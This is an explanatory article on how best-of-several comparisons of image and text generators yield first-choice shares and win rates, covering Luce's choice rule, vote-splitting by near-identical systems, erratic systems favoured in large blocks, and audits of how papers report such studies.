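# Choosing the best of several AI outputs: how win rates per quality dimension are produced and what they show

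## How a best-of-several comparison works

A best-of-several comparison is a way to evaluate generative AI systems in which a judge sees the outputs of three or more systems for the same prompt and picks the best one, often separately for several qualities such as accuracy, coherence or visual appeal. Researchers then report how often judges picked each system, as a percentage. The method suits tasks that have no answer key, such as designing a poster, because most people can still say which of four posters they prefer. Many papers that introduce a new image, video or 3D generator include a small table of these percentages, often labeled "win rate".

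A candidate is one system's output for a given prompt. A block is the set of K candidates that a judge, either a person or an AI model, sees together. A dimension is one quality on which the judge gives a separate verdict. A system's first-choice share is the percentage of blocks in which the judge picked its output as the best.

### One evaluation, step by step

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Blame Errant Words, Not the Canvas*, tried to reduce the misspelled words and malformed letters that image generators commonly produce on signs, menus and posters. They retrained one generator, Qwen-Image-2512, by reinforcement learning, in which a scoring program grades the generator's images and training pushes the generator towards higher grades. They did this once with each of three scoring programs. PP-OCRv5 transcribes the text in an image, so its grade depends only on whether the words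 match the requested text. TextPecker also marks down broken letter shapes, but gives one grade to the whole image. TextDART, their own program, grades each piece of text separately, and they paired it with a new training method. They then asked ten people to compare the three retrained generators and the original.

Researchers first choose the prompts. Any system does better on some prompts than on others, so they should fix the selection before anyone votes. *MatLoom* (2026), a study of systems that turn a phrase such as "a red brick wall" into a surface material for 3D graphics, used 20 prompts from a benchmark of 141. The researchers drew five at random from each of four sources and froze the list before recruiting participants.

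Each system then generates one output per prompt. If a developer generated ten and submitted the best-looking one, the comparison would test the system's best of ten rather than a single attempt. The MatLoom researchers avoided this by reusing outputs from a single fixed random seed, the number that sets the starting point of a generation run.

Next the researchers hide the systems' names and shuffle the order of the outputs. Hu and colleagues did both, so a participant saw four anonymous images in random positions. Some researchers go further and counterbalance the displays, so that each system appears equally often in each position. The MatLoom researchers counterbalanced only their own system, which appeared in each position of a two-by-two grid for exactly five of the 20 prompts. They placed the other three systems at random.

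Then comes the question. Hu and colleagues asked two: which image has the best text accuracy (is the text correct and legible?) and which has the best text aesthetics (does it look good and natural?). Each participant answered alone. Finally the researchers count the picks for each system and divide by the number of verdicts, where one verdict is one participant's answer for one block on one dimension. Hu and colleagues give no number of prompts in their account of the user study, but the arithmetic is easy to follow with an invented one. With 100 prompts, ten participants would give 1,000 verdicts on accuracy, and 468 picks would make a share of 46.8%. Their results were these:

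| Dimension | TextDART version | TextPecker version | PP-OCRv5 version | Original generator | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text accuracy | 46.8% | 22.5% | 9.4% | 21.3% | 100% |
| Text aesthetics | 39.4% | 22.7% | 13.1% | 24.8% | 100% |

Each row sums to 100% because every verdict goes to exactly one candidate. A participant who picked at random would, in the long run, give each system 25%. This chance level, 1/K, is the baseline needed to interpret a share. On accuracy, the TextDART version's share is nearly twice the chance level and 24.3 points above the runner-up's. This lead is clear but short of a majority, since participants preferred one of the other three systems in 53.2% of verdicts. On aesthetics, the lead shrinks to 14.6 points, and the original generator overtakes the TextPecker version for second place.

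Because the chance level depends on K, shares from blocks of different sizes should not be compared directly. In a second MatLoom study, the paper's own system took 65.5% of choices in blocks of three and 83.3% in blocks of two. Chance levels there are 33.3% and 50%, so the first result is about 2.0 times chance and the second about 1.7 times. The rival systems also differed between the two, which makes the comparison harder still. *PhysMAS* (2026), which presents a system for simulating moving 3D objects, reports its five-option and three-option studies separately for this reason.

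### Two quantities under one name

Hu and colleagues call their percentages win rates. Cohere's *Command A* (2025), the company's technical report on its language model of that name, contains win rates as well, but of another kind. Cohere's annotators saw one prompt with two answers, in random order, and chose among five responses running from "Completion A is much better" through "Tie" to "Completion B is much better". Cohere merged the strong and slight preferences and counted each tie as half a win. The two quantities therefore have different formulas:

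first-choice share = 100 × (verdicts that name the system best of K) ÷ (all verdicts)

pairwise win rate = 100 × (wins + 0.5 × ties) ÷ (wins + ties + losses)

With ties split this way, the two rates in any pairing sum to 100%, and 50% means an even match. In Cohere's results, Command A had a rate of 46.8% against OpenAI's GPT-4o on coding prompts, so annotators slightly preferred GPT-4o. The same rate put the TextDART version far ahead because it was compared with three competitors instead of one.

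Some researchers combine a system's pairwise results against several rivals into one win rate. *FigMirror* (2026), a study of systems that imitate the style of scientific figures, defines a method's win rate as the fraction it wins of all its comparisons with the four other methods. Such pooled rates do not sum to 100%, because each comparison counts toward the rates of two systems. If three systems meet each other equally often, for example, their rates sum to 150%. *Panoptic Scene Program Diffusion Transformer* (2026), which tests an image generator against a sampled pool of opponents, explicitly warns that its win rates are not shares of one contest that add up to 100%.

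A reader also cannot convert a first-choice share into a pairwise win rate by arithmetic alone. For example, the PP-OCRv5 version won 9.4% of the accuracy verdicts and the original generator won 21.3%. In the other 69.3% a different candidate won, and nobody recorded which of these two the participant preferred. Even if removing the other candidates would not change participants' preferences, the original generator's win rate against the PP-OCRv5 version could lie anywhere between 21.3% and 90.6%. Narrowing that range requires assuming a model of choice, such as Luce's choice rule, in which each option has a fixed strength and judges choose it in proportion to that strength. The PP-OCRv5 version's low share shows only that it was seldom chosen as the best of these four, since a system that came a close second in every block would have scored zero. Hu and colleagues suggest, from the low share,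 that training on a text recogniser's scores does not necessarily give people better-looking text, which may well be right, but the share alone does not establish it.

### What the judge may answer

How much information a verdict gives depends on which answers the researchers allow. Four candidates form six pairs, so a rough measure is how many of those pairs a single verdict puts in order.

When a judge must pick the best of four outputs, the choice ranks the winner above each of the three losers. It doesn't record how the losers compare with each other, how much better the winner was, or how unsure the judge felt. The method is quick, though, and every judge must commit to an answer. *Perceptually Aligned Evaluation of Style Transfer* (2026), which collected 17,568 two-way votes on images repainted in a given artistic style, deliberately left out a "no preference" option so that participants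 could not give up on a hard decision too early.

Other comparisons add a "tie" or "none" option because a lack of preference is worth recording. In a forced two-way choice, a 50–50 split may come from judges who cannot tell the outputs apart or from two groups with strong, opposite preferences. *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement* (2026), a listening study of systems that clean up recorded speech, includes a "no preference" answer to separate these cases. The researchers calculate how often listeners express a preference and, separately, which output they prefer. They also note that the option goes against an international standard for paired tests and that its effects are still debated.

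A judge may also pick several candidates. In *LEGOUI* (2026), a study of tools that generate user interfaces, participants named a first and a second choice. The LegoUI tool received 23 first choices and 13 second choices, against 11 and 13 for the chatbot Claude. Its lead is more than two to one in first choices, but 36 to 24 if both choices count equally. Researchers decide how to weight the choices. In *Capacity-Controlled Multi-View Stylization of 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2026), participants ranked their top three of six results, and the researchers gave these 5, 3 and 2 points and each remaining result 1 point. Other weights might produce a different ranking.

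Asking the judge for the worst of four candidates as well as the best requires one extra decision and orders five of the six pairs, leaving only the order of the middle two unknown. A full ranking orders all six pairs. Participants in *CAST* (2026), a study of motion capture for animated characters, ranked three animations without ties. Researchers can use such data to compute first-choice shares, mean ranks and every pairwise win rate. However, a strict ranking doesn't show how far apart the candidates are, and it forces the judge to order candidates that look alike. For that second reason, *Deep Academic Survey* (2026) allowed ties when experts ranked machine-written literature surveys. The researchers then converted each ranking into pairwise wins, ties and losses.

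Separate ratings record how far apart the candidates are. They also record how good each one is, which no choice format does, since one of the four candidates in a block will win even if all are poor. *SNR-Edit* (2026), a study of image editing, had 38 participants score every output from 1 to 5 on three dimensions and reported the means. The weakness of ratings is that one person's 4 may be another's 3. The MatLoom participants gave both choices and ratings, which put all four systems in the same order but gave rather different impressions of the gap between the top two. The winner received 59.2% of choices against 19.3% for the runner-up, and a mean rating of 4.98 against 3.60 on a seven-point scale.

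Researchers can also convert ratings into first-choice shares. In *One Evaluation Is Enough*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had participants rate four edited images from 1 to 5, averaged the ratings for each image, and counted the system with the highest average as the winner of that case. Their editor won 38.6% of cases on how well the image matched the instruction. A table of these shares looks just like the one from Hu and colleagues and also sums to 100%, but it counts cases rather than votes. A win by a tenth of a point counts the same as a win by three points.

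### What moves a percentage when the outputs stay the same

A system's win rate can change even if its outputs stay the same, because it can also depend on the competing systems, how the outputs are displayed, how wins are counted, and the sample used.

A system's win rate depends on its competitors, as pairwise data show most clearly. In *FoldSketch* (2026), a study of sketch generation, raters preferred the new system in 64.0% of votes against one competitor and 98.2% against another, so the pooled figure of 73.9% depends on which competitors the researchers chose. Command A's win rate on general prompts ranged from 47.2% against GPT-4.5 Preview to 68.8% against Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. When raters choose the best of several outputs, the competitors also take votes from each other, so a new system that resembles the leader may take votes mainly from the leader.

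Suppose judges choose among four images, one from each system, and a fifth of verdicts go to the top-left image whatever it contains. A system that wins 50% of the other verdicts gets a 60% share if its image is always at the top left. If the researchers shuffle the positions properly, its share is 45%, because the careless fifth is spread evenly over all four systems. Shuffling protects the order of the systems, but the careless verdicts still pull their shares towards the chance level of 25% and so shrink the lead. In two-way comparisons, the same precaution means swapping sides. *Open-Form Geometric Style Transfer* (2026) put its own result on the left in exactly half of the questions and mirrored the arrangement between editions of the questionnaire.

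When judges can decline to choose, a method's win rate depends on whether those answers are counted. *Dual-Scale Condition-Shift Editing for Robust Real-World Image Demoiréing* (2026), on removing the ripple patterns that appear in photographs of screens, includes the raw counts from blocks of seven. Of 558 answers on ripple removal, 417 were for the new method and 17 were "no clear best" or a similar reply. The researchers kept those 17 in the denominator and reported a win rate of 74.7%. Dropping them would have raised it to 77.1%.

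A comparison samples both judges and prompts, and in the MatLoom study the prompts made far more difference. Participants with no experience of making images chose the researchers' system 60.0% of the time, and those with some experience chose it 58.8% of the time. Across the four prompt sources, its share ranged from 40.7% to 76.7%. Each source supplied only five prompts, so part of that spread is due to chance, which confidence intervals help to measure. But a study that drew all its prompts from the least favourable source could have reported a near tie, with the system at 40.7% and the runner-up at 35.3%.

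## What a first-choice share measures in theory

A first-choice share describes one particular set of outputs, but readers usually want to know something broader, such as whether the winner would also beat the runner-up head-to-head. Inferring that from the share requires a theory of how judges choose. Psychologists and economists have worked on such theories since the 1920s, mostly to explain how people choose between sounds, gambles, products or ways of getting to work.

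### Luce's choice rule

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce published the simplest of these theories in 1959. Each option i has a fixed positive strength v_i, and a judge picks it from a set S with this probability:

P(i from S) = v_i ÷ (sum of v_j over all options j in S)

Options with strengths of 3, 2 and 1 would win 50%, 33% and 17% of the time. Only the ratios matter, so strengths of 30, 20 and 10 would give the same shares.

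When the probability of choosing A is divided by the probability of choosing B, the sum in both denominators cancels, leaving v_A ÷ v_B whatever else is in the set. The odds between two options therefore do not change when a third is added or removed, a property called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Behavioral Foundations of Nested Stochastic Choice and Nested Logit* (2021) recounts Luce's proof that choice probabilities fit his rule if and only if every pair of options has this property, so anyone who uses the rule is assuming constant odds.

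In Hu and colleagues' comparison of four image generators, the first-choice shares for text accuracy were 46.8%, 22.5%, 21.3% and 9.4%. If a fifth generator joined and took 20% of the votes, under Luce's rule the other four would lose votes in proportion to their shares. Each share would shrink by a fifth, to 37.4%, 18.0%, 17.0% and 7.5%.

The same rule applies in reverse when candidates are removed, which turns shares into pairwise win rates. If only the TextDART and TextPecker versions remain, the first should win 46.8 ÷ (46.8 + 22.5) = 67.5% of the time. The original generator should beat the PP-OCRv5 version 21.3 ÷ (21.3 + 9.4) = 69.4% of the time. From the votes alone, that last rate could be anywhere between 21.3% and 90.6%, so the 69.4% estimate depends mostly on the rule.

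*Choosing to Rank* (2018) covers the case where a judge picks the best option, then the best of those left, and so on, following Luce's rule at each step. The four first-choice shares then determine the probability of every possible ranking. After a TextDART win, for instance, the TextPecker version would come second 42% of the time. The rule can get this much from a record of winners because it excludes some ordinary cases. For example, a system that is always a close second gets a strength of zero, so the rule predicts that it would lose to every other system.

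### Where the randomness comes from

A random-utility model explains why the same candidate wins on some occasions and loses on others. The judge's impression of candidate i is u_i + X_i, where u_i is the candidate's typical appeal and X_i is random noise. The judge picks the candidate with the highest total.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a model of this kind in 1927. In its best-known version, Case V, the noise follows a normal distribution with the same spread for every option. Luce's rule follows from a different noise distribution, the double exponential, in which the probability that X falls below x is exp(−e^(−x)). Then v_i = e^(u_i), and the rule becomes the formula that economists call the multinomial logit:

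P(i from S) = e^(u_i) ÷ (sum of e^(u_j) over all options j in S)

*The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) gives a proof that is easiest to follow as a race between alarm clocks. Each option has a clock that rings at a random time, and the judge picks the option whose clock rings first. Option i's clock rings at an average rate of v_i, so the chance that it is still silent at time t is e^(−v_i × t). For option i to win at time t, its clock must ring then and every other clock must still be silent. Adding up that chance over all values of t gives v_i divided by the sum of the rates, which is Luce's rule. The impression u_i + X_i corresponds to minus the logarithm of the ringing time, which is highest for the clock that rings first.

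The theory applies even if each judge's tastes are fixed. McFadden (1976) points out in *Quantal Choice Analysis* that a person whose tastes vary from one occasion to the next is formally equivalent to a population of people with fixed but different tastes. In AI evaluations, the quality of a system's outputs also varies from prompt to prompt, and a first-choice share combines all three sources of variation.

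The choice between Luce's rule and Thurstone's model has a fairly small effect on the win rates. Yellott notes that their predictions for pairs are nearly identical, although he also proves that with three or more options only double exponential noise reproduces Luce's rule exactly. Fitting Thurstone's model, with independent noise, to Hu and colleagues' four shares gives the TextDART version a win rate of about 66% against the TextPecker version, compared with 67.5% under Luce's rule. For the original generator against the PP-OCRv5 version, the figures are about 65% and 69.4%. Both calculations assume that the noise in one candidate's appeal is independent of the noise in another's, and this assumption can distort the win rates much more if it is false.

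### Adding a copy

The economist Gerard Debreu raised the classic objection in 1960. Suppose judges split evenly between A and B, and someone adds an exact copy of B. Luce's rule and a rival theory, elimination by aspects, make different predictions:

| | A | B | Copy of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the copy is added | 50% | 50% | – |
| Luce's choice rule | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Elimination by aspects | 50% | 25% | 25% |

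Under Luce's rule the copy is as strong as B, so the total strength rises from two units to three and A's share falls from a half to a third, even though the copy offers the judges nothing new. Transport researchers call this the "red bus / blue bus" problem, because the rule wrongly predicts that painting half of a city's buses another colour would persuade some drivers to take the bus. *RLHF and IIA* (2023), a paper on training language models from human preferences, gives a similar example in which a logit model assigns "dog" and "cat" equal probability. Adding "feline" to the list would cut the probability of "dog" to a third.

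The psychologist Amos Tversky proposed elimination by aspects in 1972. *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006) describes the process. The judge considers one feature, more likely an important one, and discards every option that lacks it, then repeats this with other features until one option is left. Suppose A is a photorealistic poster, B and its copy are painted ones, and judges care equally about the two styles. Half the time, the judge considers realism first and chooses A. The other half, the judge considers the painted look first, discards A, and has to pick between two identical posters, so B and its copy each win a quarter of the votes.

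McFadden gets the same numbers from differences between people. He imagines subjects who split evenly between a pony and a bicycle, and are then also offered a second bicycle in another colour. Those who preferred the pony to the first bicycle will almost certainly prefer it to the second, so the pony still gets half the choices and the bicycles get a quarter each. Nobody has behaved inconsistently, but the odds between the pony and the first bicycle have gone from 1:1 to 2:1. The same mechanism seems likely when a panel of people votes on AI outputs, since some of them may prefer one house style to another.

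Real candidates are rarely exact copies, so the true result will often fall between the two predictions. Rieskamp and colleagues review many experiments in which people's choices violated the independence property. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested one commercial AI model and found that its result fell between the two predictions.

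Near-copies can change which option wins. In Debreu's example, a music lover prefers a Beethoven recording to a Debussy one, but once a second recording of the same Beethoven symphony is on offer, the Debussy becomes the most likely pick. Similarly, in an AI evaluation, a new method might lose to an established one by 40% to 60%. If the researchers include three near-identical versions of the established method, those could split the 60% and get 20% each, which would put the new method first with 40%. Researchers who enter several variants of their own method risk making it look weaker, because the variants take votes from each other.

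Converting such shares into pairwise win rates increases the error. *The Physics of Traffic and Regional Development* (2013) gives the example of a traveller who takes the car with 50% probability and a red bus and a blue bus with 25% each. If the blue bus stops running, Luce's rule predicts that the traveller will drive two-thirds of the time. By common sense, they would take the red bus in place of the blue one and still drive half the time. Similarly, if a method has a 40% share against three clones with 20% each, the conversion gives it a pairwise win rate of 67%, although it would actually win 40% of the time against any one clone.

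A judge who picks a candidate as the best of the whole block also prefers it to each rival separately. So if removing the other candidates would not change anyone's preferences, a system's first-choice share is a lower bound on its win rate against every rival, even when the block contains clones. Its win rate against a given rival also cannot be higher than 100% minus that rival's share. A system with a share above 50% would therefore win every pairing.

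*Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) is a good case for this test. It presents an image generator that can draw a clock showing a requested time, or a shape divided into a requested fraction. In blocks of five, 33 participants chose its images in 91.2% of verdicts on whether the time or fraction was right and in 58.8% of verdicts on appearance. Both shares are majorities, so vote-splitting cannot explain the win, even though three of the four rivals were versions of Stable Diffusion and may have split votes among themselves. On clocks alone, the appearance share was 50.3%, barely a majority.

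Hu and colleagues' winner has a first-choice share of 46.8%, so it isn't guaranteed to beat the TextPecker version head to head. Its win rate in that comparison could be anywhere between 46.8% and 77.5%. All four candidates are derived from one generator, and nobody recorded which of them looked alike to the participants. If the three losing versions looked much the same and the winner stood out, the estimate of 67.5% is too high. A true rate near the bottom of the range is unlikely, though, because the losers' shares differ too much for them to have looked identical.

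Researchers can reduce the problem when they analyse the votes or when they choose the candidates. Economists often use the nested logit, which sorts similar options into groups and applies Luce's rule first to the groups and then to the members of the chosen group. Independence holds inside a group but not across groups. Rieskamp and colleagues call such models "rather ad hoc" because the analyst has to decide the grouping. *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (2026) avoids fixed groups in AI decision models by measuring how similar the options are and discounting the redundant ones.

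Yellott's paper suggests a simpler precaution. If someone chooses among a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and then among, say, three identical servings of each, it is reasonable to expect the total probability of choosing coffee to stay the same. Luce's rule and elimination by aspects both predict this, and they disagree only when some options have more copies than others. A study with two variants of every method could therefore add up the shares for each method and get a total that does not depend on which theory is right, but this would not work with three variants of one method and one of each rival. The simplest fix is to enter one variant per method and compare variants of the same method separately.

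### Why erratic systems do well in large blocks

The number of candidates also affects which kinds of system do well, even when no system is a copy of another. Suppose four steady systems produce outputs whose quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A fifth is slightly worse on average, with a mean of −0.2, but much more erratic, with a standard deviation of 2. Judges always pick the best output.

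Against one steady system, the erratic one wins 46.4% of the time. To win a block of K, it must beat all K − 1 steady rivals at once. For an output of quality x, the chance of that is Φ(x)^(K−1), where Φ(x) is the probability that a steady system scores below x. Averaging this over the erratic system's own distribution, by numerical integration, gives the following shares:

| Candidates in the block | Chance level | Erratic system | Each steady system |
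|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 46.4% | 53.6% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 36.2% | 31.9% |
| 4 | 25% | 31.2% | 22.9% |
| 5 | 20% | 28.1% | 18.0% |
| 10 | 10% | 21.0% | 8.8% |

The erratic system would lose to every rival in pairwise comparisons, but it has the highest first-choice share once there are three candidates. In blocks of ten, its share is more than twice the chance level.

This happens because each added rival raises the quality needed to win. A steady system's outputs average 0 in quality, but the best output from four such systems averages about 1.0, and the best from nine about 1.5. A steady system scores above 1 about 16% of the time and above 2 only 2% of the time, whereas the erratic system does so 27% and 14% of the time. The erratic system also produces many poor outputs, but when judges name only the winner, a poor output counts the same as a decent second-best. In blocks of five, the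 erratic system is the worst candidate 35% of the time, which its first-choice share doesn't show.

Luce's rule fails badly here. It predicts a first-choice share of 17.8% in blocks of five from the 46.4% pairwise win rate, but the true share is 28.1%. Applied in reverse to shares of 28.1% and 18.0%, it gives a pairwise win rate of 61% instead of 46.4%. The rule assigns each system a single fixed strength, so it cannot describe a system whose relative chances depend on how good an output must be to win. Thurstone's Case V has the same limitation because it gives every system the same spread.

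People respond to spread in a similar way when they choose between gambles. In a 1985 experiment that Rieskamp and colleagues describe, each choice was between a sure amount and one of two gambles. Both gambles averaged zero, but one had a standard deviation of 5 cents and the other 50 cents. When the sure amount was a loss of one cent, 75% took the low-risk gamble and 56% took the high-risk one. When it was a gain of one cent, 30% took the low-risk gamble and 50% took the high-risk one. The riskier gamble thus did better than the safer one only when the alternative was strong, and adding candidates to a block makes the best alternative stronger.

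How much this matters in a real evaluation depends on how much the systems' spreads differ. Systems with equal spreads would keep their order at any K, and the example uses a large difference to make the effect visible. A first-choice table doesn't show whether the spreads differ, but evaluators can check by having each output rated or by asking judges to pick the worst candidate as well as the best.

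### Level, margin and comparisons between studies

A first-choice share contains no information about absolute quality. In the logit formula, raising the appeal of every candidate by the same amount c multiplies every term in the numerator and denominator by e^c, which cancels. A simple remedy is to collect ratings as well. In *CapFrame* (2026), a study of systems that find a camera angle to match a written instruction, 33 participants rated each of three images from 1 to 5 before picking the best.

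In a random-utility model, a first-choice share reflects the gap in appeal between systems relative to the noise in judges' choices, so it doesn't measure how much better the winner was. With a gap of one unit and noise on the standard logit scale, the better of two systems wins 73% of the time. If judges hurry and the noise doubles, that falls to 62%. With no noise, the better system would win every time, however small the gap. A high share can therefore mean either a large improvement or a tiny one that everyone notices.

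Shares are even harder to compare between studies. *HeatGen* (2026) tests systems that paint surface textures onto 3D models. Its 48 participants saw seven results at a time, and the new system won 37.6% of the votes, against 17.8% for the runner-up. In Hu and colleagues' blocks of four, the winner's share on text accuracy was 46.8%, against 22.5% for the runner-up. The *HeatGen* winner has a lower raw share but a higher multiple of the chance level, at 2.6 against 1.9. Under Luce's rule, the two winners' pairwise win rates against their runners-up are almost the same, at 67.9% and 67.5%.

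First-choice shares expressed as multiples of chance are not fully comparable across block sizes, because the maximum rises with the number of systems in the block. A system that wins every vote scores four times chance in a block of four and seven times chance in a block of seven. Converting shares to pairwise win rates avoids this problem, but it assumes that the odds of choosing one system over another stay the same whichever other systems are in the block. Near-identical systems and systems whose output quality varies widely both violate this assumption.

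Even after a perfect correction for K, a system's share depends on how strong its rivals are. Under Luce's rule, a system of strength 2 gets 40% of the votes against three rivals of strength 1 and 57% against three rivals of strength 0.5. A team can therefore raise its share by 17 points by choosing weaker baselines alone. If two studies share a rival, a reader could compare each winner's odds against that rival, but this again assumes constant odds, as well as similar prompts and judges. Running both winners in one new comparison would be much more reliable.

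### When the share is the right number

These limits matter when someone uses a first-choice share to estimate something else, such as average quality or the outcome of a two-way contest. But sometimes the share is exactly what one wants to know. If a designer sends the same poster brief to four image generators and prints only one result, a system's first-choice share is the probability that its poster is printed.

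For a designer who keeps only the best output, it makes sense for a first-choice share to reward an erratic system, because the failures are thrown away and the occasional brilliant output is worth having. The same holds for a user who generates several outputs from one system and keeps the best. With four attempts each, the best output would average about 1.9 for the erratic system in the example and 1.0 for a steady one.

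Vote-splitting also becomes a real effect to measure, because two near-identical products on the same menu do compete for the same customers. Market researchers want shares so they can forecast which product buyers will pick. Sawtooth Software's *The Red-Bus/Blue-Bus Problem*, a page from a survey-software manual, describes simulators that make these forecasts and warns that the logit version can mispredict the shares of similar products. The problem arises because simulators predict shares for a menu that nobody has tested, so a direct vote on the actual menu avoids it.

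The defence holds only if the block resembles the choice that users will face. It must have roughly the same systems, the same number of options and a person who looks at all of them before choosing. Many people instead use one system and take the first answer it gives, so they can't discard its failures in favour of a rival's answer. For these users, a pairwise win rate or an average rating with a count of failures would be a better guide than the share of first places, because they receive the erratic system's bad answers as well as its good ones.

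## Surveys of how published studies run and report these comparisons

Readers can interpret a first-choice share only if researchers disclose how they designed the comparison, and many disclose only part of the design. Four recent comparisons of image generators show the range of designs, and an audit of several hundred papers on generated text measures how often basic details are missing.

### Four comparisons of image generators

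Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, addressed a side effect of training image generators on an automated preference score, which is that the images become more and more alike. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation*, improved a way to teach a generator a new "word" for one particular subject, such as the user's own dog. Wang, Franzese and colleagues (2024), in *Information Theoretic Text-to-Image Alignment*, had a generator make 50 images per prompt and retrained it on the one that best matched the prompt by a statistical measure. All three teams asked people to compare their method with others, but in quite different ways:

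| | Chen and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems per block | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Participants | 20 | 100, with 4 excluded | 5 |
| Prompts | 100 | 10 questions per dimension | Random draws from 100 per category |
| What people judged | Detail, colour, match with prompt, overall | Likeness to subject, match with prompt | Match with prompt, in 6 categories |
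| Picks allowed | One | One | Any number, or none |
| Order of images | "Randomized" | Shuffled once, same for everyone | Shuffled for every block |
| Verdicts per dimension or category | Not stated | 960 | 84 |

Chen and colleagues compared their method, D2-Align, with FLUX, the generator they started from, and with three versions of FLUX retrained by rival methods. D2-Align won 61.7% of the votes on detail preservation, 45.2 points more than the runner-up's 16.5%. It won 52.2% on how well the image matched the prompt, but only 29.0% on colour consistency, where the chance level was 20%. The other four systems split the remaining 71% of the colour votes, so at least one had 17.75% or more, and D2-Align led by at most 11.25 points. Vote-splitting could explain that lead, especially as all five candidates come from the same generator, but not the majority on detail.

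Chen and colleagues don't state how many prompts each evaluator judged. Each question received 2,000 verdicts if all 20 evaluators judged all 100 prompts, but 100 if they divided the prompts among themselves. If the verdicts were independent, the 95% margin of error on the colour result would be about 2 points with 2,000 verdicts and 9 points with 100. With the 9-point margin, the confidence interval would extend almost down to the chance level.

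In a second study, the same team asked 20 evaluators to compare sets of images and pick the system whose set was most varied. On variety of tone, D2-Align won 33.7% of the votes and the original FLUX 26.7%, while two of the retrained rivals won 10.3% and 7.7%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the rival training methods destroy variety. Low first-choice shares alone don't establish that, but both rivals also scored below FLUX on an automatic measure of variation in brightness, contrast and saturation, which makes the conclusion more convincing.

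Kim and colleagues give enough detail for a reader to reconstruct their totals. They recruited 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and excluded four with invalid answer patterns, such as choosing the same option every time. The other 96 each answered ten questions per dimension, for a total of 960 answers on each dimension. The new method was chosen in 641 of these (66.77%) for matching the prompt. For likeness to the subject, it was chosen in 43.45%, closer to the 33.3% expected by chance.

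Kim and colleagues shuffled the three images for each question but showed every participant the same order. Any tendency to favour the first image therefore helps whichever system happens to come first, instead of averaging out across participants. With ten questions, the chance that a given system comes first in five or more of them is about one in five, and recruiting more participants wouldn't change that. Ten questions is also a small sample of what a generator can do, and they don't explain how they chose the questions.

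Wang and colleagues let people select every image that matched the prompt, so their percentages are approval rates rather than first-choice shares. They don't sum to 100%, and one in eight is not the chance level. On prompts about object shapes, the eight rates sum to about 130%, so people approved about 1.3 images per block on average. On prompts about non-spatial relationships between objects, the rates sum to 520%, or 5.2 images per block. The new method came first in both categories, with rates of 25.0% and 73.8%. People still rejected three-quarters of its images on shape prompts, which a forced choice would have hidden.

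The five participants completed 42 surveys, each with two blocks from every category, so each category has 84 selections. Every percentage in the table should therefore equal a whole number of selections out of 84, and 45 of the 48 do. One exception is the new method's 53.19% on texture. The nearest possible results are 44 selections (52.38%), which would tie with the best rival, and 45 selections (53.57%), which would beat it by one.

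Wang and colleagues made a more serious error in reporting a related survey. They showed people three images, each scored highest by a different automatic measure, and again let them select any number. The main text gives approval rates of 69.1%, 73.5% and 52.2% for all 46 participants, but the appendix gives those rates for just five academics. Among 25 people unfamiliar with image generation, the rates were 39.7%, 56.0% and 39.9%. The first rate in each list is for the image chosen by the researchers' own measure, and it differed most between the two groups.

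*HierarchicalPrune* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for shrinking large image generators to fit on devices with less memory. The 85 participants first picked the best of six images and then rated each image alone. The separate ratings suit the study's purpose because a compressed model only needs to be nearly as good as the original. If their images looked identical, the two models would split the votes, and a first-choice share would make a complete success look mediocre. Kwon and colleagues instead report the drop in perceived quality from the original, with 95% confidence intervals. The drop was 4.8% to 5.3% for their method, 11.1% to 14.2% for a rival small model, and 44.0% to 52.2% for two earlier compression methods.

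### An audit of papers on generated text

Four examples can't show how common these omissions are. The best recent evidence comes from language technology. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) audited human evaluations of long-form text such as dialogue, summaries and stories. The researchers started with 9,172 papers from the main computational-linguistics conferences of 2023 to 2025. They used keyword filters and a majority vote among three language models to select 1,891 papers that seemed to generate long-form text and use human evaluation. They drew 356 of these from 2024 and 2025, discarded 72 that did not qualify, and coded the other 284 by hand. A language model coded the rest of the corpus.

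The coders looked for 20 details and gave credit for any mention, whether or not it was adequate. Mei and colleagues expected most studies to report 15 or 16 of the 20. The median paper reported seven, and only five papers reported more than 13. Some of the rates were:

| Detail | Papers that report it |
|---|---|
| Qualities judged | 98% |
| Sample size | 85% |
| Number of annotators | 77% |
| Instructions to annotators | 52% |
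| Agreement between annotators | 46% |
| Image or code of the interface | 28% |
| Steps to ensure good annotations | 22% |
| Standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval | 10% |
| Filtering of bad responses | 6% |
| Power analysis | 0% |

15% of papers gave no sample size and 23% gave no number of annotators. Among papers that reported each figure, the median sample size was 170, with a range of 10 to 23,040, and the median number of annotators was three. Sample size here means the number of different examples that annotators saw, not the number of verdicts collected. No paper used a power analysis, a calculation of how many judgments a study needs to detect a difference of a given size.

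Among papers with more than one annotator, 51% reported annotator agreement, but Mei and colleagues don't always treat its absence as a flaw. Annotators who settle their differences by discussion have no disagreement left to report. Low agreement can mean that the instructions were unclear or that people have different tastes. Many best-of-several studies ask about beauty or overall appeal, and for those questions differences in taste are part of the result.

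The audit covers every kind of human evaluation, not just comparisons. Pairwise comparison appeared in 22% of the hand-coded papers and ranking in 3%, while most of the rest used yes-or-no judgments, ratings or categories. The audit has no separate category for picking the best of several outputs, and none of the 37 questions in its coding scheme concerned the number of competing systems, the order of presentation or the treatment of ties. It therefore shows that researchers often omit the basics, but not how often they shuffle the candidates. It also provides no direct evidence about papers on images, video or 3D models.

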